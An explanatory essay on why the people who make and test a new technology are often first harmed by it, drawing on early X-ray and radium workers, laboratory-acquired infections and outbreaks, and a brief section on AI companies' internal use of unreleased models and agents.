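# Producers as the First People Exposed to a New Technology's Hazards, from X-rays to AI Agents

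## What does it mean for producers to be exposed first?

The people who invent, make and test a new technology usually encounter it before the public does, so they are often the first exposed to its hazards. X-rays, for example, injured the doctors, engineers and mechanics who built and ran the early equipment, including Clarence Dally, a glassblower who assisted Thomas Edison in his X-ray work and died in 1904. Other technologies mostly harmed people who had no part in producing them. Thalidomide, a sedative that the German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling in the late 1950s, caused malformations in more than 10,000 children whose mothers had taken it while pregnant, according to Vargesson's *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis* (2015).

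Where a technology's harm first appears is a separate question from who first recognises that the technology is to blame. Even when workers fall ill first, their illness serves as a warning only once someone connects it with the work. Workers who breathed asbestos fibres fell ill, but most doctors could not identify the disease. *Sentinel Health Events (Occupational)* (Rutstein, Mullan and colleagues, 1984) cites a test of 67 physicians taking a course in lung disease, more than half of them board-certified pathologists. Only six suspected asbestosis, the lung scarring that asbestos causes, when they examined a slide chosen as a straightforward example of it. On "mystery" cases of diseases unrelated to work, 75 to 80 per cent of the diagnoses were right.

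### Terms

A *hazard* is a property of a technology that can cause harm. X-rays can burn skin and cause cancer, so an X-ray machine is hazardous even when no one is near it.

*Exposure* is contact with a hazard, measured by how much, how often and how long. All three matter because the same total can do different damage depending on how it is spread over time. *Early X-ray workers* (Kemerink, van Engelshoven and colleagues, 2015) is a study of 412 people whom the profession remembers as its radiation victims. According to the study, a single dose of 17 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation) causes long-term skin damage in half of the people who receive it. When the radiation comes in repeated smaller doses, it takes a total of 69 gray to have the same effect.

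*Latency* is the time between exposure and visible harm. Among X-ray workers who eventually died of skin cancer, Kemerink and colleagues found a median of 6 years from starting the work to chronic inflammation of the skin, 17 years to cancer or the loss of a first finger, and 31 years to death. These times varied very widely, so colleagues could learn little from one worker's good health after a decade.

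*Attribution* means tracing a harm to its cause. This is easy for some illnesses, such as coalworkers' pneumoconiosis, a lung disease caused by coal dust that hardly occurs in people who have not breathed the dust at work. Lung cancer in an asbestos worker is harder to attribute because smoking causes most lung cancers, so a doctor has to ask about both smoking and asbestos. Records often lack the necessary information. When Rutstein and colleagues wrote, only 12 of the 50 American states routinely coded a dead person's job or industry from the death certificate.

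*Detection lag* is the time between a harmful event and someone recognising it. Latency depends on the hazard and the body, but detection lag also depends on who is looking. Thalidomide's detection lag was about five years, even though a malformed limb is visible at birth, months after the mother took the drug. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, a history of drug monitoring, dates the first isolated case to 1956, and doctors in Germany and Australia confirmed the cause in 1961.

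A *sentinel case* is an illness or injury whose appearance in one group shows that others are at risk. The idea comes from medicine, where Rutstein and colleagues define a "sentinel health event" as a preventable disease, disability or untimely death that indicates a fault in medical care. One case of polio, for example, indicates a breakdown in immunisation. Their occupational version covers 50 conditions. A single case of any of them can justify a study of the workplace, or a change of materials, machinery or protective equipment. The method had a precedent in New York City in the 1930s, where obstetricians reviewed every maternal death. Maternal mortality then fell rapidly, although the reviews may not have been the only reason.

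Producers can serve as sentinels because heavier exposure tends to bring harm sooner. Kemerink and colleagues attribute the long lives of many X-ray victims partly to the slower course of skin damage at lower doses. If the makers of a device are exposed more heavily than its customers, their injuries should appear earlier and leave time to act. This warning can fail when a disease takes too long to appear. Rutstein and colleagues note that a case of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, may be of little use as a warning because the workplace where the patient was exposed may have changed completely by the time the tumour appears. The warning can also fail when producers are not vulnerable to the same injury as the people exposed later. Thalidomide damages developing limbs, so adults who handled it could not have shown that injury.

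### Who counts as a producer

The sociologist Charles Perrow divides the people harmed by a technology into four groups, according to *Book Review*, a commentary on his book *Normal Accidents* (1984) written for a university course. The book studies nuclear plants, chemical works, aircraft and similar systems, in which several small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw.

First-party victims are the operators, among whom Perrow counts other workers on the site as well as those at the controls. Second-party victims use or supply the system without running it, such as ship passengers or a driver who delivers materials to a chemical plant. They accept the risk to some degree, although a person who badly needs a job may not feel free to refuse it. Third-party victims are bystanders, such as people on the ground where an airliner crashes. Perrow does not accept that they could simply live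 elsewhere, because airports and nuclear plants are close to all the major cities. Fourth-party victims are fetuses and future generations, whom toxic chemicals or radiation can harm. They bear much of the burden of the risky activity and get no benefit from it.

The line between the first two groups is blurred, since a worker on the site who controls nothing could go into either. Perrow was writing about accidents and left out the pollution a plant gives off in normal operation. His scheme therefore does not strictly cover a drug that causes harm in normal use or a dust that causes it over a working life, but the four groups still sort those victims well enough.

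Perrow's groups depend on where a person stands when something goes wrong. A producer is any person or firm that invents, makes or tests the technology, including hired workers, so producers can fall into more than one of those groups. A test pilot is a producer because testing the aircraft is the job. An airline pilot who flies the same type ten years later is an operator in Perrow's sense, not a producer. The first radiologists were also producers, because they were finding out what the rays did while they treated patients with them. A passenger or a patient is a user. An *outsider* is anyone harmed who neither made the technology nor chose to use it, which includes Perrow's third and fourth groups.

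But the word "producers" covers people who face very different risks. A firm's directors may never go near the hazard that its mechanics handle every day. The risk was uneven even among X-ray workers. Kemerink and colleagues compared the German X-ray society's membership and congress lists for 1905 to 1908 with the roll of victims. They found that the share who later became victims was 2.8 times as high among the people who made and sold the equipment as among the doctors who used it, though the number of cases was small.

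### Five questions to ask of each case

The same five questions apply to an X-ray burn, a laboratory infection and a software failure.

1. Who met the hazard first, and who met it most? These need not be the same people. In a modern chemical plant a few skilled operators sit in a central control room, and so, as *Book Review* reports, Perrow expected most accidents of the kind he studied to hurt few workers or users. The catastrophic risk falls on those outside the fence, if the poison gets that far.

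2. How long did the harm take to show? A burn that appears within days can stop a project before anything goes on sale. If the injury takes twenty years, the product may be in every town by the time its makers fall ill.

3. Could anyone trace the harm to its cause? A rare and distinctive injury helps, and so does a record of who did what. So does a comparison with places where nothing went wrong, which investigators often neglect. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on Perrow's theory, describes how an inquiry that finds two unusual conditions after an accident will blame those two. Nobody then visits the plants that had both conditions and no accident, where the missing third cause might come to light.

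4. Did anyone listen to the people it harmed? Those nearest to the hazard often have the least authority. Operators are generally the first to take the blame, according to *Accidents, Normal*, because a firm that can fault them needs only better training and not a new design. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, critics blamed the operators for cutting back the emergency cooling water, which was what their training had taught them to do. Injured workers can also drop out of the count. American petrochemical firms gave their most dangerous maintenance work to outside contractors, whose deaths did not enter the industry's safety statistics.

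5. Did the producer gain or lose by telling? A firm may want its faults known early, when they are cheap to mend, or it may fear for its sales. The answer can change without anyone's deciding to be careless. *Accidents, Normal* gives the case of a large reinsurance company that found it could earn more by moving premiums between currencies than by inspecting the properties it covered. It cut its inspectors and took on worse risks, and the public paid for the extra fires. Hired workers make a separate calculation. Perrow observed that an operator may believe it impossible to follow every safety rule and still produce enough to keep the job, and such a worker has reason to say nothing about a near miss.

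People can disagree for a long time about when a producer learned of a hazard. Vargesson writes that it is still disputed when Grünenthal became aware that thalidomide harmed the unborn.

### AI agents and internal use

An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line (a window for typing instructions to a computer). Unlike a chatbot, which returns an answer and stops, an agent takes an action, reads the result and chooses the next action until it finishes or reaches a limit. Systems vary in how much they do without a person's approval. Because an agent acts on real files, accounts and machines, its mistakes can do damage directly, before anyone has read its output.

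Companies that build such systems are generally the first to use them. *Internal use* means a company's use of its own AI models in its work or tests, including models that it has not yet released. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define "internal deployment" more narrowly, as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that develops it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects that definition because a company may use a publicly available model for sensitive work inside its own systems. It prefers to call the exclusive kind "unreleased models". The broader sense suits a study of who meets failures first, because an engineer whose agent deletes the wrong directory suffers the same harm whether or not customers have the same agent.

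Companies delay release partly out of caution. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes companies spending weeks or months on safety testing and repairs. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before the public did. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. Delaney and colleagues think the delay has shortened since GPT-4, though companies often do not publish its length.

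The other reasons are commercial. Stix and colleagues argue that researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most expensive labour, so a model that can do part of their work may be worth more to the company if used internally than if sold. Releasing a model also lets competitors learn from it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, add that a company will trust its own systems with sensitive data and infrastructure that it would not open to a customer's agent. Some researchers expect these motives to prevail. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who gave a clear view thought that companies would keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth thought that they would release them. The sample is small, and others in the study pointed to the pressure to earn money from such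 models.

The models staff use may differ from those the public later receives. Delaney and colleagues note that insiders sometimes work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters, and that internal models can reach training systems, security controls and private code. Stix and colleagues add that companies have weaker incentives to make a model safe for their own staff than for paying customers, whose trust they need. They also expect developers to discover many of a model's abilities and faults by *dogfooding*, or using their own product in daily work, and to find some of the faults only after something has failed. They offered this as a conjecture in 2025, because companies then published very little about what their models did internally.

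## What happened to the first people who worked with X-rays and radium?

The German physicist Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in November 1895, and the first injuries followed within months. Goldberg's *The Early Days of the X-Ray* describes how people across the United States began repeating his experiment almost as soon as the news arrived.

One of the earliest X-ray injuries came from preparations to find a bullet in a child's head. According to RAD Magazine's *Revision of the 2002 Medical and Dental Guidance Notes*, John Daniel of Vanderbilt University was to X-ray the child, and the medical dean, William Dudley, volunteered as a test subject so that Daniel could work out the exposure. The test left Dudley with a bald patch. *Hazards of ionising radiation* (Doll, 1995) dates it to within three months of the discovery of X-rays. A month later, Thomas Edison complained of sore, red eyes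 after long experiments. By the end of the year, many workers had burned hands, and some felt ill in other ways.

One man exposed his abdomen to X-rays for two hours a day and developed pain and diarrhoea. The symptoms cleared after a fortnight in the country, returned when he resumed the experiments and stopped again once he shielded himself with lead, which made his case in effect a controlled test. To test the rays, the American physicist Elihu Thomson held the little finger of his left hand in the beam over several days. Lambert, in *Radiation*, a chapter in a European study of early warnings, reports that the finger was badly damaged and that Thomson publicly warned against overexposure in 1896.

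### Clarence Dally and Edison

Clarence Dally moved from Edison's lamp factory to his laboratory in West Orange, New Jersey, in 1890. When Edison took up X-rays, Dally and his brother Charles worked on the fluoroscope and a new kind of electric lamp. The fluoroscope was a hooded screen that glowed where X-rays struck it and so showed bones without a photograph. In the lamp, X-rays would make a coating inside the glass glow. In May 1896 Edison showed the fluoroscope in New York, where visitors queued to see their own bones.

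By 1900 Dally had lesions on his hands and face, and his hair, eyebrows and eyelashes were falling out. Smithsonian magazine's *Clarence Dally* describes him sleeping with both hands in water to ease the burning. When cancer appeared in 1902, surgeons amputated his left arm below the shoulder, then four fingers of his right hand, and in 1903 his right arm. The radiology historian Adrian Thomas gives a different order in AuntMinnieEurope's *Was Clarence Dally a radiology martyr or victim?* (2019), with surgeons removing his left hand first and later both arms in a single operation. Dally died in October 1904 of cancer that had spread to his chest.

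Edison wrote that he dropped the lamp after seeing Dally's hair come out and his flesh ulcerate, having decided that it "would not be a very popular kind of light". Customers would have sat under the lamp every evening, so in this case a worker's injury protected the public. In August 1903 Edison told the *New York World* that he had stopped experimenting with X-rays two years earlier, when he nearly lost his eyesight, and that radium frightened him too. He kept Dally on the payroll after Dally could no longer work.

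Edison still thought X-rays were valuable to surgeons in experienced hands, but deadly for anyone who used them continuously. He said that he had warned Dally, and that he had saved his own eyes by using a weak tube while Dally insisted on the most powerful one he could find. This is an employer's account of an employee's injury, and it does not show how much choice Dally had as a laboratory assistant.

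### Why operators were hurt most

Operators stood near the tube all day, while a patient might sit for only one picture. Early tubes had no shielding and sent rays in every direction. Operators also had to check how penetrating the rays were, which they called the tube's "hardness". The quickest way was to hold a hand between the tube and a fluorescent screen and look at the bones. Right-handed people usually held up their left hand, so it generally suffered more. When Dally's left hand became too painful, he used his right. As late as 1903, the Hamburg radiologist Heinrich Albers-Schönberg had to tell colleagues that this test was dangerous while he was drawing up safety rules for them.

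Elizabeth Fleischman, a bookkeeper in a San Francisco doctor's office, opened an X-ray laboratory in 1896. From 1898 she located bullets in soldiers whom the US Army sent home from the Spanish-American War. *The underestimated role of pioneering women in radiation oncology* (Oertel, Zielonka and colleagues, 2025) describes 12-hour working days during which she often exposed herself to show nervous patients that the procedure was painless. The exposure was dangerous partly because it caused no pain at the time.

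Elizabeth Fleischman-Aschheim had dermatitis on both hands by 1903, and she blamed the chemicals she used to develop the plates. She later recognised the hazard, and Surabhi and Ganti (2025), in *Elizabeth Fleischman-Aschheim*, report that in 1904 she was urging operators to stand behind double-plate glass and testing lead, aluminium, iron and copper as shields. By the end of that year she had cancer. Surgeons removed her right arm, shoulder blade and collarbone in January 1905, and she died that August at 38. She may well have been the first woman to die of X-ray exposure. Oertel and colleagues call her the second person to die of it, after Dally, but that cannot be right, because the profession's roll of victims includes a man named Clausen who died in 1900.

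### Why people discounted the warnings

By the end of 1896, experimenters knew that people who worked with X-ray tubes got hurt, but they disagreed about the cause. A writer named Bowles blamed the rays themselves that year. Silvanus Thompson, the first president of Britain's Röntgen Society, suspected electric charges. Others proposed the chemicals in the fluorescent screens, platinum particles from the tube, ultraviolet light or ozone. These suspicions were reasonable because operators were exposed to several of these things at once, and an injured hand looked the same whichever was to blame. Doll writes that researchers became convinced that the rays were responsible only in 1900, when Robert Kienböck published experiments on rats. William Rollins, a Boston dentist, then confirmed Kienböck's results.

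The developing chemicals misled others besides Fleischman. *Dr. Louis A. Weigel* (1904), a note in a medical journal, reports that Weigel, a surgeon in Rochester, New York, had just lost his right hand and three fingers of his left. It attributes the injuries to X-rays but adds that developing chemicals had irritated his skin and made it more susceptible. Weigel died of cancer in 1906.

People also could not feel the rays, and Lambert writes that they assumed something they could not perceive could not hurt them. He notes the irony that the same property now makes people unreasonably afraid of radiation. Many operators showed no injury for years. Some doctors attributed this to individual sensitivity, which gave uninjured operators a reason to think they were immune. Kemerink and colleagues found several who believed this until they developed chronic dermatitis, sometimes long after they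 had reduced their exposure. By then stopping work did little good, because the damage dated from their first years with the tubes.

Howell (2016), in *Early Clinical Use of the X-Ray*, reports that by 1900 medical writers widely described X-rays as essential for finding fractures and foreign objects. A surgeon could see a bullet the same day, but the harm from X-rays appeared years later, often in someone else. Rollins published more than 200 papers between 1900 and 1904 urging doctors to keep exposure as low as possible, but many ignored him.

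Some of the people most at risk from X-rays and radium also promoted them. *Radiation Evangelists* (2020) describes early adopters who argued down sceptics and later died of their work. Its leading example is Heber Robarts, who founded the *American X-Ray Journal* and was the first president of the American Roentgen Ray Society. Mihran Kassabian, a Philadelphia radiologist, played down his injuries for eight years because he feared they would discredit the new discipline, and he entered hospital for his first operation under an assumed name. His secrecy kept some of the best evidence of the danger from the public.

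When Kassabian died in 1910, an obituary, *Dr. Mihran K. Kassabian* (1910), called his life "a sacrifice on the altar of science". Such language was common. Herzig, in *In the Name of Science*, finds the same admiration for voluntary suffering well beyond radiology in the years before the First World War. This admiration may have made injuries easier to accept as a necessary part of progress, although that is hard to prove. Doll prefers "victims" to "martyrs" because these people did not know beforehand what might happen to them.

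### How many died

In 1936 the German Röntgen Society put up a monument in Hamburg with the names of 169 people who had died from their work with X-rays or radium. A supplementary list added 191 more in 1959. Doll counted 360 people from 22 countries in all.

A book of biographies accompanies the memorial, and its later edition has 404 entries. Kemerink and colleagues used these entries and added eight Dutch victims the book had missed. Of the 392 people whose profession they could establish, 253 were doctors, 57 technicians and 38 engineers. Only 21 were women. Skin cancer killed 270 of the 380 people whose cause of death is known, or 71 per cent. Another 77 died of blood diseases such as leukaemia and anaemia. Nine were electrocuted, as the tubes ran on high voltage.

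A list of the dead does not show how dangerous the work was, because nobody counted how many people were doing it. Kemerink and colleagues estimated that number with a method that biologists use to count wild animals. The biologist catches and marks some animals, releases them, catches a second batch and sees what share of it carries a mark. Here the people in the memorial book served as the marked animals, and the membership and congress lists of the German and American X-ray societies were the second catch. The calculation is:

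total workers ≈ people on the list × (future victims at work ÷ future victims on the list)

Suppose, for example, that 20 future victims were working in a country and 5 of them appear on a society's list of 100 members. The list includes a quarter of the future victims, so it probably includes a quarter of all workers, which would mean there were about 400.

By this method, the United States had about 300 medical X-ray workers in 1900 and 600 in 1903, and Germany had between 700 and 1,200 in 1905 to 1908. The risk is the number of future victims who started each year divided by the number of all starters. In the United States it was 2.5 out of 118, or 2.1 per cent, for those who started in 1900 to 1903. In Germany it was 2.8 out of about 220, or 1.3 per cent, for those who started in 1905 to 1908. The estimates for people who started in 1896 are 24 per cent in the United States and 13 per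 cent in Germany. The risk fell nearly to zero by 1935.

The figures for 1896 are the weakest. There are no membership lists for that year, so Kemerink and colleagues assumed that about the same number of people took up the work each year and inferred the risk from the number who later died. They call the result "somewhat speculative". The later figures are based on the assumption that future victims were as likely as anyone else to join a society, which was not quite true. The method also misses people who never joined, such as doctors who used X-rays occasionally and beauty-parlour workers who removed hair with them. Names missing from the memorial book make the risk look lower than it was, but do not affect the estimated number of workers.

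Some of those on the roll did not clearly die of radiation. Percy Brown, the radiologist who wrote the American victims' biographies, lost parts of his fingers and an eye to it, but TIME's *Medicine Without Armor* reports that he died at 74 of a heart ailment. Kemerink and colleagues classed 23 people as wasted by radiation but not obviously killed by it. They also found that 182 victims lost an average of 9.5 years compared with the life expectancy of the general population, though 43 of them lived longer than expected.

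### Fast harm and slow harm

X-rays caused several kinds of harm, and the time it took to recognise them ranged from months to almost half a century.

| Harm | When recognised | How |
|---|---|---|
| Burns, hair loss, sore eyes | 1896 | Operators saw it on their own bodies |
| Skin cancer | 1902 | Doctors found tumours on hands that were already damaged |
| Leukaemia, single cases | 1911 | A medical report described four cases after long exposure |
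| Leukaemia, excess among radiologists | 1944 | A researcher compared causes of death |

Operators readily noticed harm that appeared quickly. In about 1902, the Boston surgeon Ernest Codman filled 30 pages with recorded burns in *A study of the cases of accidental X-ray burns hitherto recorded*. Skin cancer took longer to develop, but people could still connect it with the work because it grew where the dermatitis had been.

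Leukaemia, a cancer of the blood, leaves no such mark, so the only way to link a radiologist's leukaemia to radiation is to check whether radiologists get the disease more often than other people. *Radiation and cancer risk* (Samet, 2011) dates the first leukaemia caused by radiation to 1911, but doctors argued about the link for decades. In 1931 a French doctor, Aubertin, reported seeing five radiologists with one form of the disease in a period when he had seen it in only one other physician. A year later another researcher could find only 14 convincing cases among radiation workers in the medical literature, and a 1934 review left the question open.

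In 1944 a researcher named March used publicly available records, matching the membership list of the American Roentgen Ray Society with death notices in medical journals. Leukaemia had caused 4.57 per cent of 173 deaths among radiologists, compared with 0.44 per cent of more than 50,000 deaths among other doctors. The tenfold difference rested on about eight leukaemia deaths, but it was too large to attribute to chance. March worded his conclusion cautiously, though he noted that some of the other doctors had also used radiation, which would have made the measured difference smaller than the true one.

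Doll attributes the delay to a lack of methods. In 1895 epidemiology, the study of how disease is distributed among people, dealt almost entirely with infections. Researchers discovered radiation's dangers from striking individual cases or from animals, and began to measure the risk to humans only half a century later. They had no agreed unit of exposure until 1928. Doll writes that between that year and 1945, specialists believed they had learned to use radiation without lasting harm to operators or patients, and that March's paper was the only evidence to suggest otherwise.

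Early estimates of how long the harm took to appear were also too short. In 1911 the German doctor Hesse calculated that skin cancer appeared on average 9 years after a person began X-ray work. Kemerink and colleagues, who could look back on the whole century, found that it took about twice as long. X-rays had been in use for only 15 years when Hesse made his estimate, so cases that took longer had not yet appeared. Anyone who measures latency soon after a technology appears will have the same problem.

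Radium, which Marie and Pierre Curie discovered in 1898, also injured the people who first worked with it. Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel, the discoverer of radioactivity, burned their skin by carrying samples in their pockets. The slower injuries were harder to identify. Edwin Leman, a chemist at the company whose dial painters later became the best-known victims of radium, died of a blood disease in 1925 after working with radium for 14 years. Marie Curie died in 1934, and historians still disagree about the cause. Doll says it was leukaemia, while Lambert says it was probably aplastic anaemia, a failure of the bone marrow. Anna Hamann, a German doctor who worked at Curie's institute in Paris, lost her fingerprints to radium and died in 1969 of a cancer under a fingernail.

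Better equipment ended the burns sooner than it ended the slow harm. In 1913 William Coolidge of General Electric devised a new tube, which manufacturers housed in metal with a single opening for the beam. It replaced most of the old tubes within a decade, according to Linton in *Moments in radiology history*. Death records contradict Linton's further claim that radiologists then stopped suffering from their exposure. *Potential biomarkers of chronic low-dose radiation exposure for nuclear medicine technologists*, a review of studies of radiation workers, reports raised rates of leukaemia and lymphoma among American radiologists who entered the profession between 1920 and 1939. In Britain the clear excess of cancer deaths was among radiologists who began before 1921.

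Researchers could still easily get the comparison wrong after 1944. In 1956 a researcher named Warren reported that American radiologists lost 5.2 years of life compared with doctors who had no known contact with radiation. Doll rejects the figure because it is based on average ages at death. Radiologists had an unusual mix of ages, and in such a group the average can be lower even if nobody is more likely to die at any given age. A more careful American study in 1965 found higher death rates among radiologists. Another study followed men the US Army had trained as X-ray technologists during the Second World War and found no increase in cancer, but it stopped in 1974, before most of them had reached the ages when cancer is most common.

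## Who caught infections in laboratories, and how were they discovered?

Doctors could diagnose a bacteriologist's typhoid far more easily than they could trace a radiologist's leukaemia to X-rays. Typhoid was a familiar disease, it appeared within weeks, and the patient usually knew which microbe was on the bench. It was harder to find out how the microbe had entered the worker's body. The German researcher Kisskalt collected 50 cases of typhoid that people had caught in laboratories since 1885, six of them fatal. He knew the route in only 23. In 16 of those, the worker had sucked liquid by mouth into a pipette, a measuring tube (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023, *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*).

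### Counting the infections

In 1950 Edward Sulkin and Robert Pike, two American microbiologists, sent a questionnaire to about 5,000 laboratories in the United States, including those of health departments, hospitals, universities and vaccine makers. They asked about unreported infections, and slightly more than half of the laboratories replied. The survey, published in 1951, listed 1,342 infections and 39 deaths from 69 kinds of microbe. Sulkin and Pike could not count infections in laboratories that did not reply, or those that staff had forgotten or never recognised.

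Pike kept adding cases, and his 1976 summary counted 3,921 infections and 164 deaths in the United States and other countries. The total went back to 1930, so it mixed old hazards with current ones. About 96 per cent of the brucellosis and typhoid cases dated from before 1955. Few laboratories recorded how many people they had exposed, which made the risk per worker hard to calculate. One estimate from Pike's data was 4.1 infections per 1,000 researchers, six or seven times the rate in hospital and public health laboratories.

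Many laboratories did not record infections. Phillips and Jemski (1963), in *Biological Safety in the Animal Laboratory*, describe Phillips's survey of 102 laboratories in 18 countries, which found 426 infections and 17 deaths over about ten years. Of these laboratories, 73 kept no written record of infections and 92 kept none of accidents.

Blacksell and colleagues searched journals, databases and online reports in English, Chinese and German, rather than surveying laboratories, for infections among laboratory staff and students between 2000 and 2021. They found 309 infections, including eight deaths. Of the 309, 243 were in North America, which probably reflects differences in publishing more than differences in infection. The search missed unpublished cases, and they excluded people who were exposed but did not fall ill. They note that the number looks lower than in the earlier surveys,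 perhaps because laboratories have become safer, but that voluntary reports may show only a small part of the total. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025) found 712 cases for 2000 to 2024. The three extra years are unlikely to account for most of the increase, which supports Blacksell and colleagues' caution about underreporting.

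### Infections without an accident

Only 215 of the 1,342 infections in the 1951 survey, or 16 per cent, followed a recognised accident such as a spill or a needle prick. Phillips and Jemski cite a related tally in which 213 of 1,087 cases, about a fifth, did so. For the largest group in that tally, the only explanation on record was that the person had worked with the microbe.

Safety staff at Fort Detrick, the US Army's centre for research on biological weapons, investigated the centre's own infections exhaustively between 1955 and 1957 to see whether a more thorough search would reveal more causes. They still found a cause in only 35 per cent of cases, although they could always find the unsafe act or condition behind a mechanical or chemical injury that kept someone off work. This suggests that laboratory workers often did not notice how they were being infected.

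Reitman and Wedum (1956), in *Microbiological Safety*, tested whether routine laboratory tasks released microbes into the air. They surrounded a workbench with samplers, each of which drew a cubic foot of air a minute through 340 small holes onto a plate of nutrient jelly. A technician then carried out the tasks with easily identified test microbes, and the researchers counted the colonies that grew on the plates from any microbes that had floated off the bench.

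Air samplers collected an average of five colonies when a researcher pulled the stopper from a freshly shaken bottle. Opening a sealed glass tube of freeze-dried culture produced 86, and running a high-speed blender with a loose lid produced 518. When the researchers dropped an ampoule of dried culture on the floor, the average was 2,029 colonies in the first ten minutes, and microbes were still in the air almost an hour later. These were undercounts, because in tests with known amounts of microbes the samplers caught only 43 to 73 per cent.

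Almost every routine task released an aerosol, a mist of droplets or particles too fine to see, and a worker could breathe it in without an accident. Reitman and Wedum concluded that for a technician "the most important source of infection is within 12 inches of his nose". The remedy was a ventilated cabinet that drew air away from the worker's face.

The experiment showed that technicians could have breathed in microbes, but not that the infected workers had caught their diseases that way. Phillips and Jemski noted this limit too, because the risk also depends on how many microbes it takes to infect someone and how long they survive in air. Outbreaks provided some of the missing evidence. In 1940, 15 of the 153 people working in one building of the US National Institutes of Health developed pneumonia from Q fever, a bacterial disease of livestock, within 54 days, according to *Assessing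 the evidence for effective biosafety risk management in Coxiella burnetii research*. Spread through the air explains these cases better than 15 separate accidents would.

Blacksell and colleagues attribute 69 per cent of recent infections to "procedural errors" and only 9 per cent to unknown causes. Their "procedural errors" cover any suspected breach of safety procedure, including poor training and the wrong protective equipment, so the small unknown share does not show that investigators can now trace most infections to their causes. For the same reason, the 69 per cent is not comparable with the 1951 figure of 16 per cent, which counted only recognised accidents.

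### Marburg, 1967

In August 1967 workers at a vaccine factory in the German town of Marburg fell ill with high fever, followed by vomiting, diarrhoea and, in the worst cases, bleeding. People at institutes in Frankfurt and Belgrade developed the same illness. All three sites had received African green monkeys from Uganda and used their kidney cells for vaccine work. In all, 31 people fell ill and seven died. Twenty-five had handled the monkeys' blood, organs or cells, and the other six caught the disease from patients.

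Doctors in Marburg first suspected an intestinal infection. They came to suspect the factory because so many patients worked there, and the monkeys because of the outbreaks elsewhere. By November researchers had identified a previously unknown virus, a relative of Ebola now named after the town. The workers' illness served as a warning because it was severe, appeared about a week after exposure and struck a group of colleagues together. That warning may also have protected the public, since the same kind of kidney cells was used to make vaccine. The workers could not have known of the danger, which came from a raw material rather than anything they had set out to study.

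### Infections that left the laboratory

Laboratory workers rarely pass their infections on. Published reports from 1979 to 2015 describe at least 2,376 infections with symptoms, and only 19 in which a worker infected someone outside the laboratory. In the exceptions, the first person to fall ill was often not the person working with the microbe.

Janet Parker worked as a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school, one floor above a laboratory that studied smallpox. She fell ill on 11 August 1978. The last natural case of smallpox had occurred in Somalia the previous October, so nobody expected the disease in an English city, and doctors first took her rash for something milder. They diagnosed smallpox on 24 August. Her mother caught a mild case and recovered. Parker died on 11 September.

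An official inquiry concluded that the virus had come from the laboratory, probably through a service duct. But a court later acquitted the university of safety offences, and the route remains unproven. The smallpox researchers did not fall ill because they had kept up their vaccinations, so there were no cases among them to warn of a leak.

In 1966, another photographer at the medical school had already caught a mild form of smallpox, which doctors did not identify for eight weeks. At least a dozen more people in the region fell ill, and there is no record of a formal inquiry into the source.

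SARS, a severe pneumonia caused by a coronavirus, spread to many countries in 2003 before health authorities stopped it that summer. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) describes how it then escaped from laboratories in three places. In August 2003, a graduate student in Singapore caught it while working with West Nile virus samples that also contained SARS virus. That December, a scientist in Taiwan caught it after hurriedly cleaning up a leaking waste bag, then flew to a conference. Neither infected anyone else.

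The virus did spread in Beijing. A graduate student at the National Institute of Virology entered hospital with pneumonia in March 2004. She worked in the section for viruses that cause diarrhoea and did not handle SARS. Investigators never established how she caught it. Her mother, who looked after her, caught it and died. A nurse who treated her also caught it and passed it to five other people. The nurse's illness led the authorities to recognise the outbreak in April, about four weeks after the student first felt unwell. They officially quarantined 747 people.

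The student was not the first person infected at the institute. Antibody tests in May showed that two other students there had caught SARS in February. Both had been in hospital at the time, and Dhawan and colleagues suggest that the institute may have known of their infections and not disclosed them. That is possible, but their hospital stays do not show that anyone had tested them for SARS. These two infections brought the outbreak to 11 cases. If anyone had identified them at once, the institute would have had a month's warning before the student fell ill.

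The largest of these escapes came from a factory. In late July and August 2019, a plant in Lanzhou, China, that made animal vaccines against brucellosis used expired disinfectant, and live bacteria escaped in its waste gas and drifted downwind. People normally catch brucellosis from livestock, and it causes fever, sweats and aching joints. The first known cases were people at a neighbouring veterinary research institute, not the plant's own workers. Tests there detected the infection in November, and by December, 181 people had tested positive.

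By the end of November 2020, 10,528 of the 68,571 people tested were positive. Dhawan and colleagues write that transmission went on for at least a year, but this is hard to reconcile with the dates they give for the leak. Wider testing could explain much of the rise. Nobody is known to have died. There had been a warning here too. In 2017, 51 animal-disease control workers in the same province tested positive after a similar outbreak from a different brucellosis vaccine.

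### Why the warning worked for some diseases and failed for others

An infection is easiest to trace to a laboratory when it is rare in the general population. Baron and Miller surveyed the directors of 88 American hospital laboratories and three reference laboratories about infections between 2002 and 2004, and compared the rates with those in the general population.

| Infection | Laboratory staff, cases per 100,000 | General population, cases per 100,000 |
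|---|---|---|
| *Brucella* (brucellosis) | 641 | 0.08 |
| *Neisseria meningitidis* (a cause of meningitis) | 25.1 | 0.6 |
| *Shigella* (dysentery) | 6 | 6 |
| *Salmonella* | 1.5 | 17.9 |

The survey covered only 45 infections, so the rates are rough, but the differences are very large. A technician with brucellosis almost certainly caught it at work, while one with a *Salmonella* infection could have caught it from food. The low *Salmonella* rate may reflect careful work, or directors may not have heard about ordinary stomach upsets.

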